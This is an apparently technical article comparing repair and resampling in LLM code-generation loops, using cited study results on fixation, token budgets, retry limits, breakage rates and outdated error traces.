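When a program fails, the loop can send it back for repair or discard it and generate a new one from the original prompt, which is called resampling. Repair can use the error trace, which holds information that the original prompt lacks, but the failed program usually goes into the prompt as well, and models tend to copy it. Most evidence on small models favours resampling. Stronger models often do as well or better with repair, though by a smaller margin than the usual comparison suggests.

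### What a second attempt is worth by itself

Reports on repair loops often give the pass rate of the first program and the pass rate after the loop. The difference combines the benefit of the error message with the benefit of another try. A second attempt raises the pass rate if the model's output varies, even if the model gets no information about the first failure.

If each attempt solves a task with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

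$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each independently generated program succeeds with probability $p = 0.5$, at least one of two succeeds 75% of the time. A loop that goes from 50% to 70% with one repair therefore does worse than generating a second program.

The formula is right for a single task, but it overstates the gain when someone puts in the average pass rate of a whole benchmark. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success on each attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average is 50%. The easy tasks are nearly all solved after two attempts, and the hard ones improve slowly:

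| Independent attempts | Formula with the 50% average (%) | Actual pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 75.0 | 59.0 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 63.5 |
| 5 | 96.9 | 70.5 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 82.6 |

A task that fails on the first attempt is more likely to be hard. In this example, hard tasks make up 90% of the first failures, so a second independent attempt solves only 18% of the failed tasks, well below the 50% average. The loop that reached 70% with one repair therefore did better than resampling, which would have reached only 59%.

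Real models show the same pattern. In Arimbur's tests, Llama 3.1 8B solved 67.1% of HumanEval with its first program. The formula predicts 99.6% after five attempts, but five fresh programs per problem solved only 79.9%. The first program was generated at temperature 0 and the fresh ones at 0.8, but that difference can't account for such a large gap. The resampling baseline therefore has to be run on the same tasks rather than estimated with a formula.

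### Matched budgets

In a matched-budget comparison, every method gets the same number of attempts or the same number of tokens. Counting attempts is simpler but favours repair, because a repair prompt includes the failed program and its trace and so uses more tokens. If a fresh program has a 10% chance of solving a task, two independent fresh programs have a 19% chance of solving it. A repair that uses as many tokens as those two programs must succeed more than 19% of the time to be the better choice.

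Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, first put the question in these terms. To avoid the uneven comparison in the Self-Debugging experiments, Olausson and colleagues counted every program that a repair method produced. If the model writes $n$ first programs and then $r$ repairs of each, the total is

$$k = n + nr$$

and the method has to beat $k$ independent programs from the same model.

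For GPT-4 on the APPS benchmark, ten first programs with one repair each (20 in total) reached a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs. Two first programs with ten repairs each (22 in total) reached 0.97 times the baseline. Across the models and benchmarks, extra first programs consistently improved the result relative to resampling, while extra repairs of the same program mostly didn't, probably because a larger set of first programs is more likely to include one that is nearly right.

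Gains were larger on hard problems. With repair, GPT-3.5 beat its low baseline on competition-level tasks by up to 34% in relative terms. But Olausson and colleagues couldn't predict in general when repair would do better, because the tasks a model repairs easily are often those it also solves easily on a fresh attempt.

They traced much of the weakness to the model's diagnosis of its own errors. They asked 16 programmers to explain the faults in 40 failed GPT-4 programs, then had GPT-4 repair the programs using either those explanations or its own. The repairs were correct 52.6% of the time with the human explanations and 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were plainly wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 from people.

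### Fixation on the failed program

Besides bad diagnosis, repair can fail because of fixation, a model's tendency to reproduce its own failed program with small edits. For example, if the first program uses an algorithm that is too slow for the time limit, a model that sees the program may tidy its loops and resubmit it. A model that sees only the specification may choose a faster algorithm instead.

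Verma measured this with a design borrowed from drug trials, in which a placebo separates the effect of a treatment from the effect of being treated. The tests used MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests per problem, and Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote one program for each of 378 tasks, and on the tasks it failed it got up to eight retries under each of four conditions:

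- **Resampling** repeated the original prompt.
- **Placebo** added the failed program and a notice that it was wrong.
- **Feedback** added the failed program and the test output, with the failing input, the expected value and the actual value.
- **Reflection** added the same material and asked the model to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

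| Model | First program | Resampling | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, feedback scores 12.2 points higher than the first program alone but 6.1 points lower than resampling. The test output gave no detectable improvement over the placebo at any model size, even though it quoted inputs from the same tests used for scoring. At 7B, the four conditions are too close to separate.

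Resampling also used the fewest output tokens at every model size. The abstract's figure of 2.5 to 5.5 times fewer compares resampling with reflection. Plain feedback used about twice as many as resampling at 1.5B, but only about a tenth more at 3B and 7B.

To measure fixation, Verma compared the text of consecutive programs. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Reflection reduced the copying by roughly a third, which probably explains why it worked best of the three conditions that showed the model its own code.

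Longer prompts might also have caused the result, so Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the first prompt. The examples made no significant difference at any model size. Running the 1.5B model at full numerical precision instead of in compressed form didn't change the result either.

The penalty shrinks as first attempts improve. Verma repeated the test on DeepSeek-Coder, another model family, and found a correlation of 0.96 between the first program's pass rate and the size of the penalty. Part of this is arithmetic, since a model with fewer failed programs has fewer retries in which to lose ground. Dividing the penalty by the number of failures removes that part:

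| Model | First program correct (%) | Placebo's deficit against resampling (points) | Deficit per 100 failed first programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1 | 13.8 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 56.6 | 6.1 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8 | 6.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9 | 1.9 | 7 |

The deficit per failure stays roughly level for the three smallest models and falls only for the two largest. Verma attributes the fall to better models writing failed programs that are better starting points, so copying them does less harm. Copying was about as common at 7B as at 1.5B.

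Copying also occurs outside program repair. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call software tools. All six were more likely to write a particular call after the prompt showed that call and its error message. With greedy decoding, they wrote exactly that call on 19% of items after seeing it fail and on none before. Most of the increase came from having the call in the prompt. The wording of the error message made little difference, though in one environment it slightly increased the repetition, possibly because it named the tool and the bad argument again.

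### Facts from the failed run

Verma's feedback condition always included the failed program, so it can't show how much test results help without one. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) separated the parts of the prompt further. The experiment used three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and paired each with tasks on which it had already written eight programs without passing the visible tests. For each of the 290 pairs, the model wrote four new programs under each condition. A program counted as correct only if it also passed hidden tests.

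| Added to the original prompt | Pairs solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and up to six failed checks, with input and expected output | 26 |
| The failed checks alone | 15 |
| Failed program and general advice in the same layout (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed program alone | 8 |

Including the failed program alone did harm, and adding the test facts made up for it. The test facts' advantage over the placebo, 26 against 11, is too large to attribute to chance in this sample. But the failed program and test facts together only matched resampling. In a further run, İşcan left out the code and added only the sentence telling the model that its solution had failed, and the models solved 23. The instruction to try again was therefore not the main problem, although longer prompts could still account for some of the harm, since the prompts with code were more than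 three times as long.

Resampling tied with code and facts, but each method solved 20 pairs that the other did not. This does not establish that a loop should use both methods, because two separate runs of resampling would also solve different tasks by luck, and the experiment has no second run to compare.

İşcan then looked for cases where repair did better. When the best earlier program had passed at least a third of the visible tests, repair with code and facts solved ten more pairs than resampling. When it had passed none, repair solved eight fewer. This fits the idea that a program is worth editing only if it is nearly correct. But İşcan made this split after seeing the results, and a new run on 69 of the near misses did not confirm it. Repair with code and facts beat resampling by six pairs, which could be chance, and beat the placebo by one.

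The choice of tasks put resampling at a disadvantage, because for each pair, eight independent programs had already failed. Repair still didn't beat resampling.

### Guidance that did not depend on the failure

A third study found a large gain over resampling, but the gain did not come from diagnosing the failure. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder 7B write programs for a simulated robot arm to lift a cube or stack one cube on another. They allowed up to five retries for each of 252 programs that failed on the first attempt, and reset the scene before each retry.

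In the main method, a set of rules assigned each failure a label, such as "object grasped but not lifted". A lookup table then matched the label to short prewritten instructions, such as to call the lift function after the grasp. The prompt for the next program included these instructions but not the failed program.

| Method | Failures recovered within five retries (%) |
|---|---|
| Instructions matched to the failure | 85.3 |
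| Instructions for a different failure on the same task | 86.1 |
| One fixed set of instructions per task | 86.1 |
| Resampling | 68.3 |
| Rules from the original prompt, repeated | 61.1 |
| Matched instructions, with the failed program to edit | 21.4 |

Matching the instructions to the failure made no detectable difference. The advantage over resampling held when Aphale and Singh fixed the token budget (15.9 points at 2,000 tokens and 14.7 at 5,000), so it did not come from longer calls. Repeating rules already in the prompt didn't help, which suggests the useful instructions supplied knowledge the model lacked, such as how to order the robot's steps.

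The fixed instructions can also be given before any failure. In a separate test on 700 new scenes, a prompt that included them from the start solved 36.9% on the first attempt, compared with 19.3% for the standard prompt. After six attempts it had solved 92.4%, compared with 89.6% with matched instructions after each failure and 73.1% with resampling. It also used the fewest tokens per solved scene. The new prompt's general wording was different too, so the instructions may not account for all of the first-attempt improvement.

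The instructions could also be wrong for the task. Picking up a nut requires gripping its rim, but the template for a failed grasp specified the centre. Recovery on that task was 82.5% with the matched instructions and 97.5% with resampling.

### Where the three studies agree

In all three studies, putting the failed program in a small model's prompt lowered the success rate or left it unchanged. The largest drop was in the robot study, where editing the failed program recovered 21.4% of failures and generating a new one from the same instructions recovered 85.3%. Aphale and Singh also changed the wording of the request, so they don't attribute the whole drop to the failed code.

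The studies differ on whether the content of feedback matters. Verma found that test output had no effect beyond the placebo, while İşcan found that it did. Aphale and Singh found a large effect from instructions unrelated to the particular failure. Verma's and İşcan's results conflict less than they appear to. İşcan's effect reversed in a second sample of 60 pairs and nearly vanished in the run on near misses, so it may be small or depend on the tasks.

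A failed test shows that a result is wrong, but the model still has to work out why, whereas the robot instructions told the model what to do. A model that can't diagnose its own error gets little help from test output and a lot from instructions. That would also explain why the human explanations helped GPT-4 so much, though none of these studies compared the two kinds of feedback directly.

### Stronger models

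The picture changes with better models. Arimbur gave four models up to five attempts each on HumanEval, either as one program followed by up to four repairs or as five fresh programs:

| Model | Repair (%) | Resampling (%) | Repair tokens | Resampling tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 79.9 | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 86.0 | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 92.7 | 102,000 | 223,000 |
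| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 90.9 | 112,000 | 231,000 |

Only the weakest model did better by generating a new program than by repairing the failed one. The differences are small, at most six problems out of 164. Repair also ran at temperature zero while resampling ran at 0.8, so the comparison mixes the effects of feedback and randomness.

Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens than resampling, but a fair comparison would stop both methods in the same way. Repair ended at the first success, while resampling appears to have drawn all five programs for every problem, even when the first one solved it. At about 280 tokens per fresh program, resampling with Llama 3.3 70B would have used roughly 65,000 to 80,000 tokens if it had also stopped at the first success, less than the 112,000 that repair used.

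Tests on models from 2026 show that even models that write equally good code vary widely in how well they use feedback. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models on seven benchmarks, giving each either $K$ independent attempts or $K$ attempts with feedback after each failure. On HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval which was used to test four of the models, the best and worst models were 10.8 points apart after five independent attempts. The gap was 51.7 points when models received details of the failed tests after each attempt, so the worst model can't have solved more than about 48% even with feedback. Some models resubmitted the same answer unchanged, another case of fixation.

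This matters when choosing a model. Yen and colleagues simulated a builder who tests candidate models on ten HumanEval Pro problems, then uses the best one in a repair loop on other problems. The success rate in the loop was 70.8% when the builder chose the model using five independent attempts, and 96.8% when the builder used three attempts with feedback, which had a slightly lower testing cost.

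On one of the other benchmarks, which tests reasoning in specialist domains, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 solved at most about 14% of tasks with independent attempts and up to 50% with feedback. Another model wrote that feedback as a critique. Some critics in the study could see the grading criteria, which few real loops can provide, so this result is weaker evidence about error traces than the coding results are.

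Very strong models leave little room for either method. On the stacking task, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B recovered the same 52 of 55 failures with Aphale and Singh's instructions as with resampling. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) reports a similar ceiling for agents that write code for small devices, with GPT-5.4 succeeding in 13 of 15 runs without feedback and 14 with full feedback. A weaker model with 35 billion parameters succeeded in 4 runs without feedback, 8 with a pass or fail signal and 10 with full feedback, but gained nothing from checking its own work. The study had no resampling condition, so some of the gain from feedback may come from the extra attempts.

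### Agents in real repositories

Coding agents face the same choice on a larger scale. They can run tests after every edit, or read the code carefully and submit a fix. Lin and colleagues compared the two approaches on 200 tasks, half from SWE-bench Lite and half from SWE-bench Verified. In the restricted condition, the prompt prohibited running tests and the project's dependencies were missing. In the other, agents could run anything. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved.

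| Agent and model | Lite, no execution | Lite, free execution | Verified, no execution | Verified, free execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 64 | 64 | 67 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 74 | 73 | 73 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 7 | 6 | 13 | 14 |

For the two commercial agents, executing code freely added 1.25 points on average, which is within the noise. Across all three agents and 200 tasks, 547 of 600 outcomes were the same in both conditions. Execution turned a failure into a success 29 times and a success into a failure 24 times. Without execution, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took about half as long, but Codex saved much less.

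Lin and colleagues found two reasons in the agents' logs. First, the agents rarely needed execution to find the fault. In tasks they solved both with and without running code, the commercial agents edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either setting. Only 48.8% of Claude Code's attempts to reproduce the bug in those tasks produced output that pointed to the faulty code.

Second, the test results were often misleading. The commercial agents made a single edit and never changed it in 54% to 66% of cases. Among failures where the agent ran a test after editing, its own tests passed in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex. The weakness of self-written tests described earlier therefore also appears in work on whole projects.

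The experiment doesn't show that execution is useless. Its 100 tasks per row and benchmark were enough to confirm that the two conditions differed by less than five points in only one of the six comparisons. In a stricter version that blocked the test commands, Claude Code resolved 63% of tasks on Verified, compared with 67% with free execution. The models are also a generation or more behind those of late 2026, and they may have seen fixes for some of these public issues during training. However, the agents' fixes with and without execution mostly differed in their text, which is evidence against plain memorisation.

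This also does not compare repair with resampling, because each agent submitted one fix in either condition. It is relevant to the choice because it shows how useful feedback is when the agent has no reliable test. By contrast, Tao and colleagues' Qwen repair agent resolved 69.4% of issues on SWE-bench Verified when it could see the real failing tests, 8.2 percentage points more than without tests. The same agent had done worse with tests from its own model than with none.

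OpenCode, a weaker agent, did best when its prompt allowed a single test run, scoring 14% on Lite and 17% on Verified. It did worse with no test runs or unlimited runs. With unlimited runs, test output filled its limited context, and it more often submitted no fix.

### Choosing the next attempt

Repair is worthwhile when the failure reveals something that the model didn't know and can use. If the first program failed by chance, generating a new one takes less compute. The table applies this rule to give a default for each case. "Small" means up to about 8 billion parameters, a threshold based on models from 2024, so a newer small model may belong in the other column.

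| What the loop sees | Small model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| A crash that names the fault, such as an undefined name or a method that doesn't exist | One repair, then a fresh program | Repair |
| A failed visible test, with its input | Fresh program | Repair, showing the input, the expected output and the actual output |
| Only a verdict of pass or fail | Fresh program | Fresh program |
| The same mistake in several fresh programs | Add the missing rule to the specification, then a fresh program | The same |
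| A repair that nearly copies the failed program | Fresh program, with the failed one left out | The same |

The first row is based on the high repair rates for such crashes and on Arimbur's suggestion that weaker models should repair errors with a clear diagnosis and resample after assertion failures. It is the least certain row for small models because none of these studies compared the two methods separately for each type of error. A nonexistent method is the clearest case for repair, because the model will probably call it again in a fresh program unless told not to.

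The evidence for stronger models in the second row includes the experiment that wrote execution traces into the program. Repair with one trace beat generating new programs on tasks with visible tests. The same experiment supports the third row, since new programs did slightly better on contest problems with hidden tests. On Necula's Eurostat questions, where the loop had no access to the right answer, resending the request worked as well as returning the error.

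The fourth row comes from the robot study. If several independent programs make the same mistake, the prompt is probably missing something, and adding one sentence can fix the problem for every later task of the same kind. Someone should check that sentence against the specification before adding it, because a rule that is right for cubes can be wrong for nuts.

A builder with a few dozen failed tasks can check these defaults by allowing each task as many repairs as fresh programs, at a temperature above zero, and stopping each method at its first success. Only tasks that exactly one method solves help show which is better. If there are only five such tasks, even a 5 to 0 split has about a 6% chance of arising between two equally good methods, so a close result justifies choosing the cheaper one.

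## How many retries to allow

In Arimbur's tests, the first repair solved more problems than the next three together, and later rounds needed more model calls per problem solved. These results favour a limit of two or three repairs for short functions. Tasks in which each fix uncovers another error can justify more. The loop also needs rules for stopping before the limit, because an extra round can break a correct program.

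### What each round adds

Arimbur allowed seven models up to four repairs per problem and recorded the pass rate after each one. The table gives the percentage of the 257 MBPP problems solved so far:

| Model | First program | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.7 | 86.4 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 90.7 |
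| Llama 4 Scout | 65.4 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 85.6 | 88.7 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.8 | 81.7 | 85.6 | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8 | 86.8 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.5 | 85.2 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 |

Across MBPP and HumanEval, the first two repairs brought 76% to 95% of each model's total gain.

To see what the later rounds cost, count the calls. The loop calls the model once per round for every problem still unsolved. Llama 3.3 70B solved 174 problems with its first programs, so the first repair round took 83 calls. Those calls solved 48 problems and left 35 for the second round. The table continues the calculation and adds up the same figures for all seven models:

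| Repair round | Llama 3.3 70B: calls | Newly solved | Calls per solution | Seven models: calls | Newly solved | Calls per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 48 | 1.7 | 612 | 278 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 35 | 8 | 4.4 | 334 | 64 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 27 | 1 | 27 | 270 | 36 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 26 | 2 | 13 | 234 | 9 | 26 |

One model's later rounds are too noisy to set a retry limit by, since they rest on one or two solved problems. Across all seven models, the third repair took 7.5 calls per solution, not much more than the second, but the number rose sharply for the fourth. The pattern is the same on HumanEval, where the four repairs took 2.9, 7.2, 8.1 and 28.5 calls per solution. Some of the later calls probably went to stalled runs, in which the model returned the same failed program.

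Twenty-six calls for one solution may still be worth the money. At two cents a call they cost 52 cents, less than a few minutes of a programmer's time. Better reasons to stop retrying are that the same calls might solve more problems if they were used to write fresh programs, and that every further attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass the visible tests. If a wrong program passes them 2% of the time, and attempts are independent, ten wrong attempts have an 18% chance of producing at least one false pass.

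Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, ran longer loops. They took four published repair tools and a plain repair loop, gave each ten repairs, and repeated this with three inexpensive models. The table gives the average increase in completed tasks over the previous step, as a percentage of that step's figure:

| Tool and task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 | Largest gain in repairs 6–10 |
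|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, writing tests | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, writing code | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| The same, with no tests in the first prompt | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

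The two OpenCodeInterpreter rows differ only in whether the first prompt contained the tests. Without them, the first repair increased the number of completed tasks almost tenfold, because the repair prompt gave the model its first information about what the tests required. A very large gain from the first repair can therefore mean that the specification left out information already available in the loop.

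Returns don't always fall this fast. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a system that repairs software packages that fail to build. With GPT-5-mini, one iteration repaired 28.8% of 219 packages, two repaired 43.4% and three repaired 53.9%. The second iteration took 4.9 attempts per extra package repaired and the third took 5.4, so the third was nearly as productive. A likely reason is that a build often stops at its first error, so later errors appear only after earlier ones are fixed. The experiment ended at three iterations, so it doesn't show where the returns would have dropped.

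The number of retries to allow also depends on the model. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini improved steadily with each iteration, while models without built-in reasoning levelled off early.

The limits in published systems vary more than this evidence suggests. INTERVENOR allows three turns, PyCapsule five repairs, and PairCoder ten iterations. MapCoder allows up to 25 attempts, with at most five on any one plan. LDB normally allows ten, and in one experiment that raised the limit to 20, the last 15 added only 2.4%. SAFEdit (2026), a system for editing existing code, stops after three because earlier work found that a modest number balances accuracy and cost well. Blueprint2Code allows five repairs, then writes a new program from its next-best plan.

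### The Debugging Decay Index

*The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) proposes a formula for choosing the retry limit separately for each model. The formula starts from the effectiveness of an attempt, which the paper's appendix defines as the number of problems solved at that attempt divided by the number still unsolved before it. For Llama 3.3 70B in the table above, the four repairs have an effectiveness of 58%, 23%, 4% and 8%.

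Adnan and Kuhn assume that effectiveness falls by a constant factor with each attempt:

$$E(t) = E_0\, e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $E_0$ is the effectiveness of the first program, $t$ counts the repairs, and $\lambda$ is the decay rate, which they estimate by fitting the curve to a model's results. The builder then chooses $\theta$, the percentage of the initial effectiveness that may be lost before the loop should change course. Setting $E(t)$ equal to the remaining share, $E_0(100-\theta)/100$, and solving for $t$ gives the cut-off:

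$$t_\theta = \frac{\ln\!\left(\frac{100}{100-\theta}\right)}{\lambda}$$

Qwen2.5-Coder has a decay rate $\lambda$ of 0.4624. With $\theta = 80$, its cut-off is $\ln 5 / \lambda = 1.609 / 0.4624 \approx 3.5$, which rounds up to four repairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a decay rate of 1.3297 and reaches the same threshold after two repairs.

The curve fits 13 of the 18 models tested on HumanEval very well and one fairly well. It fits Code Llama 7B, Llama 2 7B and a version of GPT-4 poorly, and the formula can then give useless answers. Llama 2 solved under 4% of the problems with its first programs, yet its cut-off for $\theta = 80$ is 14 repairs. GPT-4 failed only 16 problems at first, which leaves little data for a curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved everything in about two attempts, so it had no curve. The paper gives two decay rates for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, 0.474 in its results table and 0.330 in the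 text, and the difference moves the cut-off from four repairs to five.

Adnan and Kuhn describe the decline as a loss of debugging capability, but some of it would occur even if the model's ability never changed. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, each with a fixed chance of success, the first attempt solved 50% of the tasks and the second solved 18% of those that remained. A third attempt would solve only 11%, because few easy tasks would remain. Verma found diminishing returns under every retry method, including resampling. By the second retry the models had achieved 46% to 53% of their attainable gain, and by the seventh the returns were close to zero.

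The fresh-start experiment is better evidence that the failed attempts themselves do harm. Nine models each had six attempts per problem. In one arm they kept repairing, and in two others the harness cleared the conversation at the calculated cut-off and gave the model only the original problem. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval solved, with the cut-off in brackets:

| Model | Repair throughout | Fresh start at $\theta = 50$ | Fresh start at $\theta = 80$ |
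|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 (2) | 57.3 (4) |
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5 | 72.0 (1) | 70.1 (2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 (1) | 81.7 (2) |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3 | 86.6 (1) | 85.4 (2) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 (1) | 90.2 (2) |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 (3) | 91.5 (5) |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3 | 93.9 (1) | 96.3 (3) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2 | 95.1 (2) | 94.5 (4) |
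| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 (2) | 95.1 (3) |

Starting fresh did better in 16 of the 18 comparisons and solved one fewer problem in each of the other two. The largest gains were for models that left many problems unsolved, and for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 those gains came from starting again after a single repair.

The results support starting again early, but they don't show that the formula picks the right moment. Adnan and Kuhn both computed and tested the cut-offs on HumanEval, and they didn't compare the formula with starting again after two repairs for every model. They also warn that a decay rate from one set of problems doesn't carry over to another. A builder who has the per-round counts can read the cut-off from them without fitting a curve.

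### Repeated programs and repair history

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (ICML 2026) tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over ten repair attempts on four benchmarks, in Python and Java. The first repair produced 53% of the total gain in tests passed. By then, runs that eventually succeeded were already 46 points ahead of the others. A run with no visible progress after one repair is therefore a poor candidate for nine more.

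When the prompt contained only a critique of the latest program, about 38% of the runs that never recovered reproduced the same wrong program for ten attempts. When it contained the full history of refinements, about 49% did. Including the full history didn't raise the recovery rate overall, and it lowered the rate by 7.5 points on competition-level problems.

A short record of failed attempts may still help, as it did for TraceCoder's analysis agent, but pasting every old program into the prompt gives the model more failed code to copy.

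A harness that checks for repeated programs by comparing raw text misses repeats that differ only in spacing or comments. In Python, comparing the output of `ast.dump(ast.parse(program))` ignores both, because it compares parsed structure. The harness should compare each new program with all earlier ones, since a loop can alternate between two versions.

Whether a failed program recovered depended mostly on the task. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover on tasks where at least one other first program from the same model had passed as on tasks where every first program had failed. Generating a few independent programs at the start therefore helps predict whether repair will work. If all of them fail, a long run of repairs will probably fail too, and it is better to review the specification or the choice of model first.

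### When another round does harm

A round of revision can fix a wrong program or break a correct one. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, describe the balance with two rates. The repair rate $\alpha$ is the share of wrong programs that the round makes correct, and the breakage rate $\beta$ is the share of correct programs that it makes wrong. If a share $q$ of the programs is correct before the round, the change is

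$$\Delta q = (1-q)\,\alpha - q\,\beta$$

Another round lowers the number of correct programs on average when

$$q > \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

In their main experiment, Qwen2.5 7B started from wrong programs for 30 HumanEval tasks, with five runs per task, and had to revise each program three times even if it had become correct. When the model received an up-to-date error trace before each revision, 82.0% of the 150 runs had a correct program after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. The share of runs that had been correct at some point rose from 82.0% to 85.3%, so 16% of the runs had a correct program at some point but not at the end.

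These percentages give the two rates for the second revision. Before it, 123 programs were correct and 27 were wrong. It fixed 4 of the wrong ones, so $\alpha$ was about 0.15, and broke 26 of the correct ones, so $\beta$ was about 0.21. The break-even share is $0.15/(0.15+0.21)$, or about 41%. Since 82% of the programs were already correct, a revision with these rates was bound to reduce the number of correct programs. The first revision had a repair rate of 0.82 and no correct programs to break. The programs still wrong after it were harder to fix, and the second revision could also break the many correct ones.

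Small models can have much higher breakage rates. McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, tested loops of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on HumanEval, with and without early stopping. Early stopping returned a program as soon as it passed, whereas without it the model kept refining the program.

| First program → repair | Correct first programs | Broken without early stopping | Solved after three rounds with early stopping |
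|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B → Llama 3.2 3B | 69 | 43 (62%) | 99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B → the same model | 76 | 33 (43%) | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B → Llama 3.2 3B, with a step that analyses the error | 78 | 45 (58%) | 102 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B → the same model | 132 | 19 (14%) | 136 |

Without early stopping, 11 of the 12 refinement rounds across these four loops broke more programs than they fixed, with net losses of 6 to 22 problems, and the other round fixed as many as it broke. With early stopping, all four loops ended with more problems solved than they started with. Each result comes from a single run, and the tests that stopped the loop also scored it, so the last column shows the best result such a loop could achieve. The coding model solved its four extra problems in the first round and no more in the next two.

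The balance is worst when the loop has no tests and the model decides whether bugs remain. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5 7B repeatedly review and fix 800 C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Some of the programs were correct and some were not, and the models had no test results or record of earlier edits.

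When Gemini made one small edit at a time at temperature zero, it fixed about 2% of wrong programs per round and broke 29% of correct ones. At those rates, taken from runs that began wrong and runs that began correct, another round breaks more programs than it fixes if more than about 7% of them are already correct. When Gemini rewrote the whole file, it fixed about 10% and broke 17%, which raises that threshold to 38%. Many runs of small edits ended in a cycle, with the model adding a change in one round and removing it in a later one. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and a wrong one, so the final answer depended on when the loop stopped.

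### Outdated error traces

A correct program is at particular risk when the prompt contains a trace from an earlier version. Gao and colleagues tested this by starting every run from the same fixed programs. They took 27 tasks with one wrong and one correct program each, and ran each combination of program and feedback five times. For the correct programs, one kind of feedback was a genuine failure trace that belonged to the wrong version. The table shows how many of 135 correct programs a single revision broke:

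| Feedback in the prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Trace from the current program | 5 | 4 |
| Pass or fail for the current program | 0 | 4 |
| No test result available | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text as long as the outdated trace | 2 | 17 |
| Outdated trace from the wrong program | 12 | 34 |

With an outdated trace, the larger model broke 25% of the correct programs, compared with 3% when the trace was current. With neutral text of the same length, it broke 13%, so part of the harm came from the extra text or from the request to revise. The prompt allowed the model to return a program unchanged, but with the outdated trace it edited 81.5% of the correct programs.

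One task asked for a cipher that shifts each letter by four places, and the faulty version shifted by twelve. Given the corrected program and the old failure report, the 7B model changed the shift from four back to twelve in all five runs. The inputs and expected outputs in the report were correct, but the failure was wrongly attributed to the current program.

Outdated traces can reach a prompt in several ordinary ways. A harness may restore an earlier program but keep the newer trace, or run tests in parallel and receive an old result late. A coding agent's context also holds the output of every test it has run, including failures it has since fixed. If the model corrects the sales function and the old TypeError then reappears in the prompt, the model may treat the correction as a failure and replace it with a version that counts missing days as zero.

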